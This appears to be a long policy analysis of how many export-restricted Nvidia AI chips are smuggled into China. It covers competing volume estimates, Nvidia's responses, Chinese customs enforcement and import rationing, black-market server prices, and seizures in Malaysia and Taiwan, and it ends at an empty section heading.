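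The agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adopted the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Allen does too, and his testimony cites interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with members of eight smuggling networks.

One new case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 chips to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public. That is a natural response to learning about more smuggled chips, but exposing such a large scheme could also mean that investigators now see more of the trade, in which case the number of undiscovered chips should not rise in proportion.

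The CNAS model may underestimate the total. Grunewald and Fist thought it only about 20% likely that smugglers were using genuine cloud companies as fronts in 2024, in addition to small traders. Megaspeed is such a company, if the suspicions about it are right. However, Grunewald and Fist also expect their method to understate how difficult smuggling is, which would make their estimate too high, because they modelled how a scheme could succeed rather than how it could fail.

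Customs statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone, and importers would have declared them to China Customs. There are innocent explanations for some of the gap, since countries often record the same trade differently. For example, China may list a Malaysian-made server shipped through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia lists it as an export to Singapore.

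Shipment-level records show far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for consignments that named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement, because it counted only chips named in the documents, and careful smugglers don't name them.

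### A billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to a Reuters article, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025). The Financial Times found distributors in three Chinese provinces selling H100s, H200s and B200s. Reuters could not verify the report.

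The $1 billion is an estimate based on the contracts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). A contract doesn't prove that the goods arrived, but the Financial Times also obtained photographs of packaging and installed equipment, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Sellers were asking about $489,000 for a unit the size of a large suitcase, around 50% more than the US price. The size and price suggest an eight-chip server, and at that price $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers containing 16,000 chips.

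Epoch AI assumes that only 55% of the chips were B200s and estimates a total of about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. A full year at that pace would bring in 176,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because the newspaper was giving a minimum, but most of Epoch AI's 2025 figure has to come from other cases or from undocumented smuggling. The $1 billion may also include Supermicro servers that prosecutors later counted in their own case.

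### Nvidia's denials

When the AI company Anthropic warned of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales". Two months later, Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia also argued to Reuters that building a data centre from smuggled products makes little technical or financial sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. The lack of support is a real handicap, although ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair Nvidia's hardware.

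Since then, Hsu has pleaded guilty in the Hao Global case and prosecutors have brought the much larger Supermicro charges. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. If that is right and most of those chips arrived before 2026, one broker handled about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole trade.

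It is more doubtful that the 50,000 Megaspeed chips were smuggled than when Epoch AI published its estimate. Nvidia now says that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it "counted every one". It has not published how many it found at the new sites. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia reported visiting said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If every chip is accounted for, the simplified total at a 25% detection rate falls from 612,000 to about 434,000.

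By October 2026 Nvidia no longer denied that smuggling happens, but it called the trade "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials were pointing to gaps in the company's checks on its customers that same month. Nvidia's description is fair relative to its sales, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. But the controls are meant to limit China's capacity, and the same chips may make up a third of that.

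### Do the controls still work?

Smuggling on this scale is serious, but it does not mean the controls have failed. Grunewald and Fist, who want much tougher enforcement, conclude that the controls "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". In their model, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, and about 6% of the capacity it acquired for running AI models. They quote the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who said that year that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

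Rising prices suggest that the controls were becoming more effective. In the cases that journalists documented in 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. The Financial Times found that buyers were paying a 50% premium by mid-2025. At that price, a fixed budget buys a third fewer chips, and they come without support from Nvidia.

The case that the controls are working is weaker for 2025 than for 2024. ChinaTalk estimates that China has smuggled in about as much capacity as it has legally imported since 2020, roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents each, and that Chinese companies can rent another million or so abroad. Even so, it puts China's total at 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world's. If the true amount of smuggling is near the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips make up most of the capacity inside China, and it would be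 hard to argue that the controls do more than raise costs. The evidence can't rule that out, but it's more likely that the controls work despite letting many chips through.

### After 2025

None of these estimates extends past December 2025. Epoch AI saw reasons for smuggling to fall afterwards, since the US had relaxed its rules on paper and investigators had disrupted several large operations. But the legal supply that might have replaced smuggled chips has mostly failed to arrive. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, a small fraction of what BIS had approved. (The true number may be higher. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter would work out at $60,000 for each of those 40,000 chips.)

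Chinese buyers therefore still had a reason to use the grey market, especially for Blackwells, which they could not get under licence. In October Tom's Hardware reported that Lava, an Israeli security company, had identified 32 banned B300s, a newer Blackwell model, in the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, and finding 32 chips provides almost no evidence of how many are smuggled into China in total.

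### The size of the search

Even the large estimates describe a small amount of cargo for a customs service. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate had travelled in eight-chip servers, the servers would have weighed roughly 7,600 tonnes in total, less than Hong Kong's airport handles in a day. Smugglers could also spread the shipments over two years and many other routes.

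## What has China's own customs crackdown done?

All smuggled chips have to get past Chinese customs to reach a buyer on the mainland. Until autumn 2025, smugglers had little to fear from these checks. China has since tightened its border checks, but mainly to limit imports of American chips, including some that the US allows to be sold to China. Grey-market prices have risen steeply over the same period, though customs checks are only one possible reason.

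### The October 2025 inspections

The main account of the crackdown, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* (October 2025), relies on three unnamed people. They said that teams of customs officers had gone to major ports in the previous few weeks to carry out strict checks on semiconductor shipments.

The officers first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. In mid-September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other technology companies to cancel their orders. Customs coordinated the port checks with the regulator. It is unclear whether the instruction covered all Nvidia products or only the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), the Financial Times removed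 the word "all" from its September story, so that it referred only to the RTX Pro 6000D. The newspaper's October article again refers to all Nvidia products.

Only one of the three people made the claim that matters most for smuggling, which is that the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch those that breach US controls. Two said that some officers were also looking for false declarations in past imports. Reuters could not verify the report, and China Customs did not respond to either news organisation.

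The account is believable because Beijing openly discouraged purchases of the same chips and later restricted the H200 too. But it doesn't include the number of shipments inspectors opened or chips they found, so it can't show how much smuggling the inspections stopped.

### When paying the tax was enough

Before the crackdown, Chinese customs did little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties, according to the Financial Times. China had no rule of its own against importing the H100.

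Official records from that period suggest that companies felt little need to hide their hardware. In the spring of 2025 Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the invoices were in the records of China's tax administration and listed server models that came only with restricted chips. These were domestic sales, so they don't show how the servers entered the country, but a company trying to hide its hardware would probably not have given the tax authorities the model numbers.

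The old practice may have survived the crackdown in part. In October 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing published *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"), an investigation of the trade in servers built around the B300, a Blackwell chip that the US bars from China. One supplier told the magazine that importers had to state clearly what the goods were and where they came from when they declared them at the mainland border. In September a broker tried to bring AMD servers, which are also restricted, from Hong Kong to Shenzhen. The parties argued over who would pay the 13% value-added tax, because the seller would cover only 10%. A mainland trading company eventually took over the deal, including the customs declaration.

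Another broker told the magazine that B300s now had to be disguised to get into China. Both accounts could be true, since customs may treat an AMD server differently from a B300, or one port may be stricter than another. None of these people is an ideal witness, and the man who arranged the AMD deal had been to prison for smuggling leopard cubs.

The broker who spoke of disguises looked for B300s by searching public customs and tax information for trading companies that had declared technology products and suddenly paid a lot of tax. He then called them to offer his services. Customs officers could do the same search much better because they have the full declarations.

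### What customs can charge

Reselling a US-restricted chip is not in itself an offence in China, whose government rejects the American controls as an abuse of trade policy. Chinese customs can therefore impose penalties only when someone breaks Chinese law, such as by hiding the goods, describing them falsely or failing to pay the tax. It issues fines under the Customs Law and its implementing regulations, according to the General Administration of Customs' *中华人民共和国海关行政处罚裁量基准（一）* (2023), a guide for officers who set penalties.

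More serious cases are crimes. Article 153 of China's Criminal Law covers smuggling that evades import taxes. A 2014 interpretation by the country's top court and prosecutors sets the usual threshold at 100,000 yuan of unpaid tax for an individual and 200,000 for a company. VAT on a server worth 2 million yuan, roughly what an H200 server cost in China in autumn 2025, comes to 260,000 yuan, so hiding a single server would be enough for a criminal case.

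People who arrange the deal, the payment or the transport can also be liable. Caijing warns brokers that they could be charged as accomplices to smuggling. Caixin's *How China is Cracking Down on Border Trade Smugglers* (2024) describes a case unrelated to chips, in which police arrested the owner of a Yunnan logistics company and four colleagues in 2023 over false trade declarations. It also describes lengthy prison sentences for this kind of offence.

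An importer who declares an H200 truthfully and pays the VAT is harder to prosecute. Officials have not said publicly how they decide which H200s to admit, so it is unclear what offence, if any, the importer would commit by applying for entry without approval. Customs can still stop the chip without a prosecution by refusing to release it.

### Why Beijing restricts imports

Industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for the crackdown. The inspections began with two chips that the US allowed to be sold to China. Targeting them directly protects Chinese chipmakers but makes little sense as a way to stop smuggling. According to the Financial Times, senior officials had concluded that domestic chips now performed about as well as the weakened Nvidia models, and China aimed to triple its output of advanced semiconductors the following year.

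That policy has had some success. Huawei's Ascend chips had 28% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, against 34% for Nvidia, according to *热点｜中国的芯片产业已经反向开始卡脖子了？*, by a commentator who writes as 斯凯有话说 (2026). According to the same article, Huawei's 910C has 60% to 70% of the performance of an H100, and Chinese chips are a workable substitute for running AI models but not yet for training them.

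Bargaining with Washington is a plausible second motive. Beijing blocked the H200 in January 2026, when President Trump was due to visit in April. Reva Goujon, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told Reuters that Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said that Beijing thought Washington was desperate to sell. The German broadcaster DW (2026) carried both comments in Chinese. These are outsiders' inferences, and Beijing's leverage may be modest. 斯凯有话说 calculates that sales to China of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

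Security concerns may also have motivated the crackdown. An internet regulator led the September 2025 campaign, and Chinese commentary mentions fears that American chips contain backdoors, or hidden means of outside access. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the concerns behind the later limits on purchases. But Beijing has since let its leading AI companies install H200s, and officials convinced that the chips were compromised would presumably have started with less important users.

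Tax explains the older practice better than the crackdown. At the $27,000 a chip that Chinese companies were quoted in January, 600,000 H200s would cost $16.2 billion, and VAT at 13% would bring in about $2.1 billion. Beijing has been refusing bulk imports on that scale, so it must care more about something else. (Businesses can often deduct import VAT from the VAT they owe later, which makes the net revenue smaller still.)

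### From a block to rationing

Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than either the US or Chinese government allowed them to buy. They had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, according to DW, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. That month, weeks after Trump said he would permit the sales, Chinese customs was told to block the chips. The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. Officials did not say whether the measure was temporary, and Reuters could not determine whether it covered existing orders.

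The block held through the spring. On April 22 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate committee that the Chinese had not bought a single chip.

By July Beijing faced a shortage of computing capacity for training AI models. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The Straits Times reports that each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and that the total might be fewer than 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the purchases were meant to relieve the training shortage temporarily and that self-sufficiency was still the goal. Beijing wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors when running finished models.

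The first substantial deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). James reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. If so, each company could bring about a tenth of its licensed chips into the mainland.

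A company that smuggles its own licensed H200s from Hong Kong to its data centre in Guangdong is evading China's rules but may not be breaking American ones. If a broker sells the same chips to a different user, the broker has deceived both governments.

### The Hong Kong stockpile

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Three people said that small quantities had also travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

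If the figure is right, the chips in those warehouses have nearly as much computing power as all the hardware that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. Beijing's refusal to sign import approvals would then be keeping out more capacity than any known anti-smuggling operation. The chips can't simply be used where they are. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them need up to 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Hong Kong can't power them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

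The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, however. Hopper sales to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $890 million. Adding all $2.4 billion of licensed sales from the following quarter gives about $3.3 billion, enough for some 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Nvidia or its suppliers might still own most of the stockpile, in which case the sales would not yet appear as revenue. The two sources might also have counted chips on order. It seems safe to say that many licensed chips are waiting, but the 600,000 figure is less reliable.

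When a journalist asked about the stockpile on November 9, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China's position was consistent and referred the journalist to "the competent authorities".

A stockpile this close to Shenzhen is an obvious temptation for smugglers. In September one of the brokers in the Caijing investigation visited three Hong Kong warehouses and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100s and more than ten H200s. These may have been unrelated to the licensed stock, but the visits show that a broker could inspect restricted servers just across the border.

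### What prices reveal

Prices are the best available test of whether chips have become harder to smuggle. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne.

That was an asking price, and buyers may have paid less. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement result on October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight would cost 3.5 million yuan, but this is not directly comparable with the asking price because a complete server also needs processors, memory and networking. Each card still cost about $65,000, more than twice the $27,000 quoted to Chinese companies in January.

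Prices for servers with the newer B300 chip have risen even faster. The December 2025 figure below comes from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), and the June figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Both articles report figures from a Financial Times survey of chip traders. The two latest figures come from Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and Fang (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

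| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 4 million yuan | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | Caijing |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | More than 15 million yuan | Caijing |
| October 10, 2026 | More than 17 million yuan | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million (about 23 million yuan) | Ferreira |
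| Early December 2026 | $3 million (about 20 million yuan) | Fang |

A higher price can mean that fewer chips are getting in, that more people want them, or both. Suppose 1,000 servers a month reach Shenzhen. The price would rise if customs stopped half of them, but it would also rise if all of them got through and twice as many companies wanted one. Nobody has a count of the chips getting in, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

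The timing suggests that the port inspections don deserve little of the credit. Two months after the Financial Times reported them, a B300 server still cost about 4 million yuan, or $570,000. Estimates of the American price range from just under $400,000 to $550,000, so the Chinese premium was between almost nothing and about 40%, down from around 50% for a comparable server in mid-2025. If the inspections had cut off the supply of Blackwells, the premium should have gone up. Traders may have been selling stock already in the country, which would have delayed the effect, but most of the increase came much later, in the summer and autumn of 2026.

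By then, American prosecutors had also brought the Supermicro case in March, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened investigations, and memory chips had become more expensive everywhere. Tom's Hardware mentions these alongside the Chinese block on H200s. Even servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 in about six months. Buyers seem to have been short of almost any kind of computing power.

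Chinese companies were also losing the option of renting GPUs abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. Later that month the new US licence rule for foreign data centres took effect. Customers who could no longer rent overseas had to look for computing capacity in China.

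Rental prices show that the shortage is local. From mid-November to early December, the cost of renting a B300 rose by nearly 10% in China but fell by about 7% in the United States, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to Fang. Growing worldwide demand for AI would have raised both prices. But the comparison can't distinguish the effect of tighter Chinese border controls from that of the new American rule, which sent more Chinese customers to domestic suppliers.

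The H200 is a better test of Beijing's own border controls, because Washington licenses it and the chips are already in Hong Kong. Mainland buyers pay far more for it than Nvidia quoted its customers. If traders could move the stockpile across the border freely, they would do so until the price gap closed. Some of the gap must come from US licence conditions, which stop approved customers from selling to whoever pays most. But Beijing's refusal to approve bulk imports probably explains a large part of it, and there is more evidence for that effect than for any reduction in Blackwell smuggling.

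### Quotes without servers

Some of the highest prices may be for servers that do not exist. The broker who searched tax records spent two months in Shenzhen looking for B300s without completing a deal. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposed to be staying, and everyone he asked was another middleman. A single server can lead to dozens of offers as middlemen pass the offer along, each adding a margin.

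Rising prices also made sellers unreliable. According to Caijing, a supplier might agree to deliver a B300 server for 7 million yuan and find that it would sell for 13 million by the time it arrived. Even after paying a 30% penalty of 2.1 million for breaking the contract, the supplier would be 3.9 million yuan better off selling it to someone else. The first buyer then had to go back to the market, which added to the demand for servers available immediately.

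Reports from late November and early December differ on how many B300s were for sale. A Shenzhen reseller said that B300s had sold out, according to Fang. A week earlier, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands had apparently gone on sale after the new US rule, and that one Shenzhen vendor was also selling to Russians and Iranians. Those foreign sales suggest that the market had not really run out.

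### The missing cases

No mainland Chinese customs seizure notice or court judgment involving restricted AI chips seems to be publicly available. If Chinese customs had been catching many smuggled AI chips, some evidence should have become public by now. The best-known investigation, of the American trading firm Tower Research, became public through the press.

The silence doesn't prove that nothing happened, since China doesn't publish every judgment and a notice might describe the goods only as electronics. But customs does publicise other seizures. *Customs authorities crack down on toy doll smuggling* (Zhao, 2025) reported that several offices publicised seizures of Labubu dolls and other collectible toys in the spring of 2025, including 318 taken from three travellers at Changsha airport.

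The closest public chip case comes from Hong Kong, which has a separate customs service. In November 2025, Hong Kong Customs X-rayed two private cars leaving for the mainland and found false compartments holding 1,386 ordinary computer processors and 1,700 solid-state drives. Together they were worth HK$4.77 million, or about $610,000, less than the asking price of one H200 server a year later. The case shows that officers can find small components in a car when they X-ray it. An eight-chip server weighing 130 kilograms would be harder to hide, although a smuggler could remove the chips and carry them separately.

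Beijing may have a reason to avoid publicising any chip cases. A trial would have to identify what the defendant imported and perhaps who was going to use it. DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) reported in March that Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, both known for defence research, had recently acquired Supermicro servers containing A100s. Publishing the details of such a purchase would mostly help American investigators.

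### Will Beijing keep policing chips its own firms need?

Beijing has a good reason to keep control of imports, because it wants large companies to buy Chinese processors and a free flow of Nvidia hardware, licensed or smuggled, would weaken that policy. The policy appears to be working on some of these companies. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fang.

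Beijing has much less reason to hunt for every smuggled B300. No Chinese company would pay five or six times the American price if a Huawei chip could meet its needs, so smuggled B300s probably take few sales from Huawei. They also give China computing power it can't buy legally. When a shortage began to slow model training in 2026, Beijing relaxed its limits on the H200, which suggests it will make exceptions for companies it considers important.

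Users of restricted hardware don't seem to face much risk from the authorities either. One investor told Caijing about a private data centre in Guizhou with about 512 H200 units, 128 H100s and 64 B300s, all rented to a large internet company and running at full capacity. The brokers outside the Shenzhen hotel were also easy to spot, so the police could have questioned them about smuggled servers if they had wanted to.

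Chinese customs will most likely enforce selectively, holding back large shipments that would disrupt the government's plans for domestic chips and taking less interest in small ones that fill a gap in supply. American officials would welcome the seizure of any smuggled Blackwell chips, but they could not count on the inspections continuing. Beijing could relax them whenever its AI companies needed the chips badly enough, and it could do so quietly because it has never announced the inspections.

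## What do inspections at transit ports and airports catch?

Most smuggled chips pass through at least one other customs territory before they reach mainland China, so officers in places such as Malaysia, Taiwan and Hong Kong can stop them there. Between May and October 2026, officers in Malaysia and Taiwan stopped three large batches totalling 158 AI servers. That is probably less than 1% of what smugglers move into China in a year.

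### How customs chooses what to open

Goods in transit may leave an airport within hours, and officers can open only a small share of them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime has long estimated that under 2% of shipping containers are screened.

Customs usually starts choosing what to inspect before the plane lands. The airline or forwarder sends its cargo list electronically, and software gives each line a risk score using rules that officers have written. The score rises if the company is new, the description is vague, the value doesn't fit the weight, or the route makes no commercial sense. Most cargo scores low and moves on. For the rest, an officer reads the papers and may ask for an invoice or a permit, send the goods for scanning, or open the crate. Many customs services also pick some cargo at random to find out what their rules miss.

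The software has little data on transit cargo, often just a description, a weight and some company names, with no value or tariff code. The smuggler writes the description and can register a new company in days.

Checking weight and declared value together would be more useful. Thirty AI servers at about 130 kilograms each weigh 3.9 tonnes. If the sender declares their true value of $12 million, that comes to about $3,100 a kilogram, which should stand out among ordinary computer parts. The sender can avoid this by declaring $200,000. That value will not match the bank transfers or the insurance, but officers at a transit airport seldom see either.

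A tip-off avoids the problem of scoring because officers already have a company name or a flight number. It can come from a foreign government, a seller, a police investigation into something else or, as in Operation Gatekeeper, people in the trade. Customs services rarely reveal which seizures began with a tip-off, since that could expose the informant.

### Why a server is hard to pick out

Cargo X-rays show shape and density, so they are good at exposing things that don't belong. On June 10, 2026, Malaysian customs seized 4,760 cartridges of methamphetamine-laced vape liquid hidden in computer casings, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A scan can reveal that kind of concealment because cartridges look out of place inside a computer, but it would show nothing unusual about an AI server inside a server case.

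A trained operator might recognise the eight large heat sinks of an AI server in a scan, but the image would not show which chips were under them. The H20, which the US has licensed for China, comes on the same type of eight-chip board as the H100. Servers stacked on a pallet are also harder to recognise because they overlap in the image. Airlines and forwarders already screen a lot of air cargo, but they are looking for explosives, which a smuggled server does not contain.

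The tariff code is too broad to help, and customs has little tax reason to look closer. Members of the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement charge no import duty on most computers and computer parts. Calling a server "components" therefore saves no duty, so a system designed to find unpaid duty would have no grounds to flag it.

Opening the crate answers most of these questions. The label on the case normally gives the model and serial number, and the manufacturer can look up who bought it. But the officer has to know that the model needs a permit. A quick look would not have exposed the false labels in Gatekeeper. Taking a 130-kilogram server apart to read its circuit boards ties up staff and delays cargo that may be lawful.

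### Powers in a free zone

Malaysia made both of its announced seizures in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Companies can store, repack and re-export goods in such a zone without paying import duty, because the goods have not entered the country for tax purposes. That makes the zone a convenient place to change a shipment's papers.

The tax exemption does not protect the goods from inspection. The Revised Kyoto Convention, the main treaty on customs procedure, has an optional annex on free zones that lets customs check goods there at any time. But officers still need an offence to act on. A false description may be enough for a fine, but they can hold the goods more easily if moving them without permission is itself illegal.

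On July 14, 2025, under pressure from Washington, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for high-performance AI chips of US origin under the Strategic Trade Act, the country's export control law. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule covers export, transit and transshipment. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause for goods not on the Act's list, and told traders to give 30 days' notice.

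The rule makes an inspector's job much simpler because the inspector does not have to prove that the servers were going to China or that anyone broke American law. If the chips are covered and nobody has a permit, the inspector can hold them. The rule also covers transit, so a smuggler can't argue that the goods were only being moved between planes.

Malaysia's permit rule has two weak points. Officials rely partly on what the applicant tells them about the end user, so an applicant who names a convincing false buyer could get a permit. The rule also refers to "US origin", but origin on a customs form normally means the place of manufacture, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Malaysian officials apparently apply the rule to American-designed chips wherever they were made, but a defendant might contest that in court.

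The rule controls the movement of chips rather than their use. In 2025 Malaysia investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country to develop AI. The Straits Times reported that investigators found no evidence of illicit trade.

### The two Kuala Lumpur seizures

On June 5, 2026, officers inspecting cargo in the free zone found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Customs valued the servers at RM52.9 million, or about $13 million. The airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, said the papers described them as "computer components" and gave Malaysia as a transit stop. The servers were bound for another Asian country, and The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that they lacked the necessary permits.

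AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the second seizure, on October 15. Officers found 30 servers worth RM49.5 million (about $12 million) that had been declared as "electronic components". The servers had come from one Asian country and were also bound for another. Zulkifli's successor, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said the sender had routed them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the next leg. To help with each investigation, customs called in a Malaysian firm that had facilitated the shipment.

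Officials said inspections led to both finds but didn't explain why officers chose those pallets. The officers may have followed a tip, a risk score or, in October, a company name from the June case. Officials also withheld the final destination, citing the investigation, and the reports don't identify the chip models or the owners. China is the likely destination, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

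The values are a clue to the hardware. The October servers come to RM1.65 million each (about $400,000), close to the American price of a B300 server. The June servers come to only RM735,000 each (about $180,000), well below the roughly $300,000 that an eight-chip H100 server has sold for. The June servers may have held older or fewer chips, or customs may have taken the value from an invoice that understated it.

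Aspalila linked the two shipments to one syndicate and at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The two announced seizures alone add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were either small or left out of a deliberately rough figure. Customs does not seem to have announced those cases separately. The October shipment suggests that losing 72 servers in June did not stop the syndicate.

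### The Keelung servers

Taiwan's seizure stopped the last part of a much larger order. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung say Flying Tiger Technology got Supermicro's approval to buy 130 B300 servers by promising to run them in Taiwan. 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, traces the plan to February 2025, when the company's managers allegedly arranged to control a firm in Japan that could pass servers on to China.

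Prosecutors say 74 of the 130 servers reached Chinese buyers. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 never left Taiwan. Their declared destination was Japan, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

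That destination was probably correct for the first flight. Taiwan sends a lot of electronics to Japan, so a customs officer would have had little reason to question it. The alleged lie was about what would happen to the servers afterwards.

Accounts differ on how the authorities discovered the smuggling. *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年* (葉, 2026) reports that customs noticed something unusual about the 56 servers and demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光* (2026), from the Taiwanese television news site 三立新聞網, says that prosecutors discovered the scheme by accident while investigating drug smuggling. Supermicro credits its own cooperation with the authorities for the arrests of two former employees.

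All three published accounts could be true, but they don't show whether customs questioned the shipment before or after the drug investigation began. If customs questioned it first, an ordinary document check exposed a network that had already got 74 servers out. If the drug investigation came first, officers may have known which cargo to hold.

Investigators searched twelve sites on May 20, 2026. They seized 50 servers, which the suspects had bought for NT$700 million (about $22 million), according to *涉走私輝達GB300至中港澳 美超微、青雲、是方電訊遭檢方搜索*, a news report reposted by the blogger dodobear (2026). Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* includes a photograph the coast guard took that day of servers in a Keelung warehouse. The indictment lists 56 servers, and the reports don't explain the other six.

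It is also unclear what the export declaration for those servers contained. The reposted report refers to false names for the goods, while Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) refers to fraudulent declarations about sales. By August the prosecutors' case centred on false end-user papers, and 葉 reports that prosecutors also accused some suspects of preparing fake website material and export applications.

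### The offence Taiwan lacked

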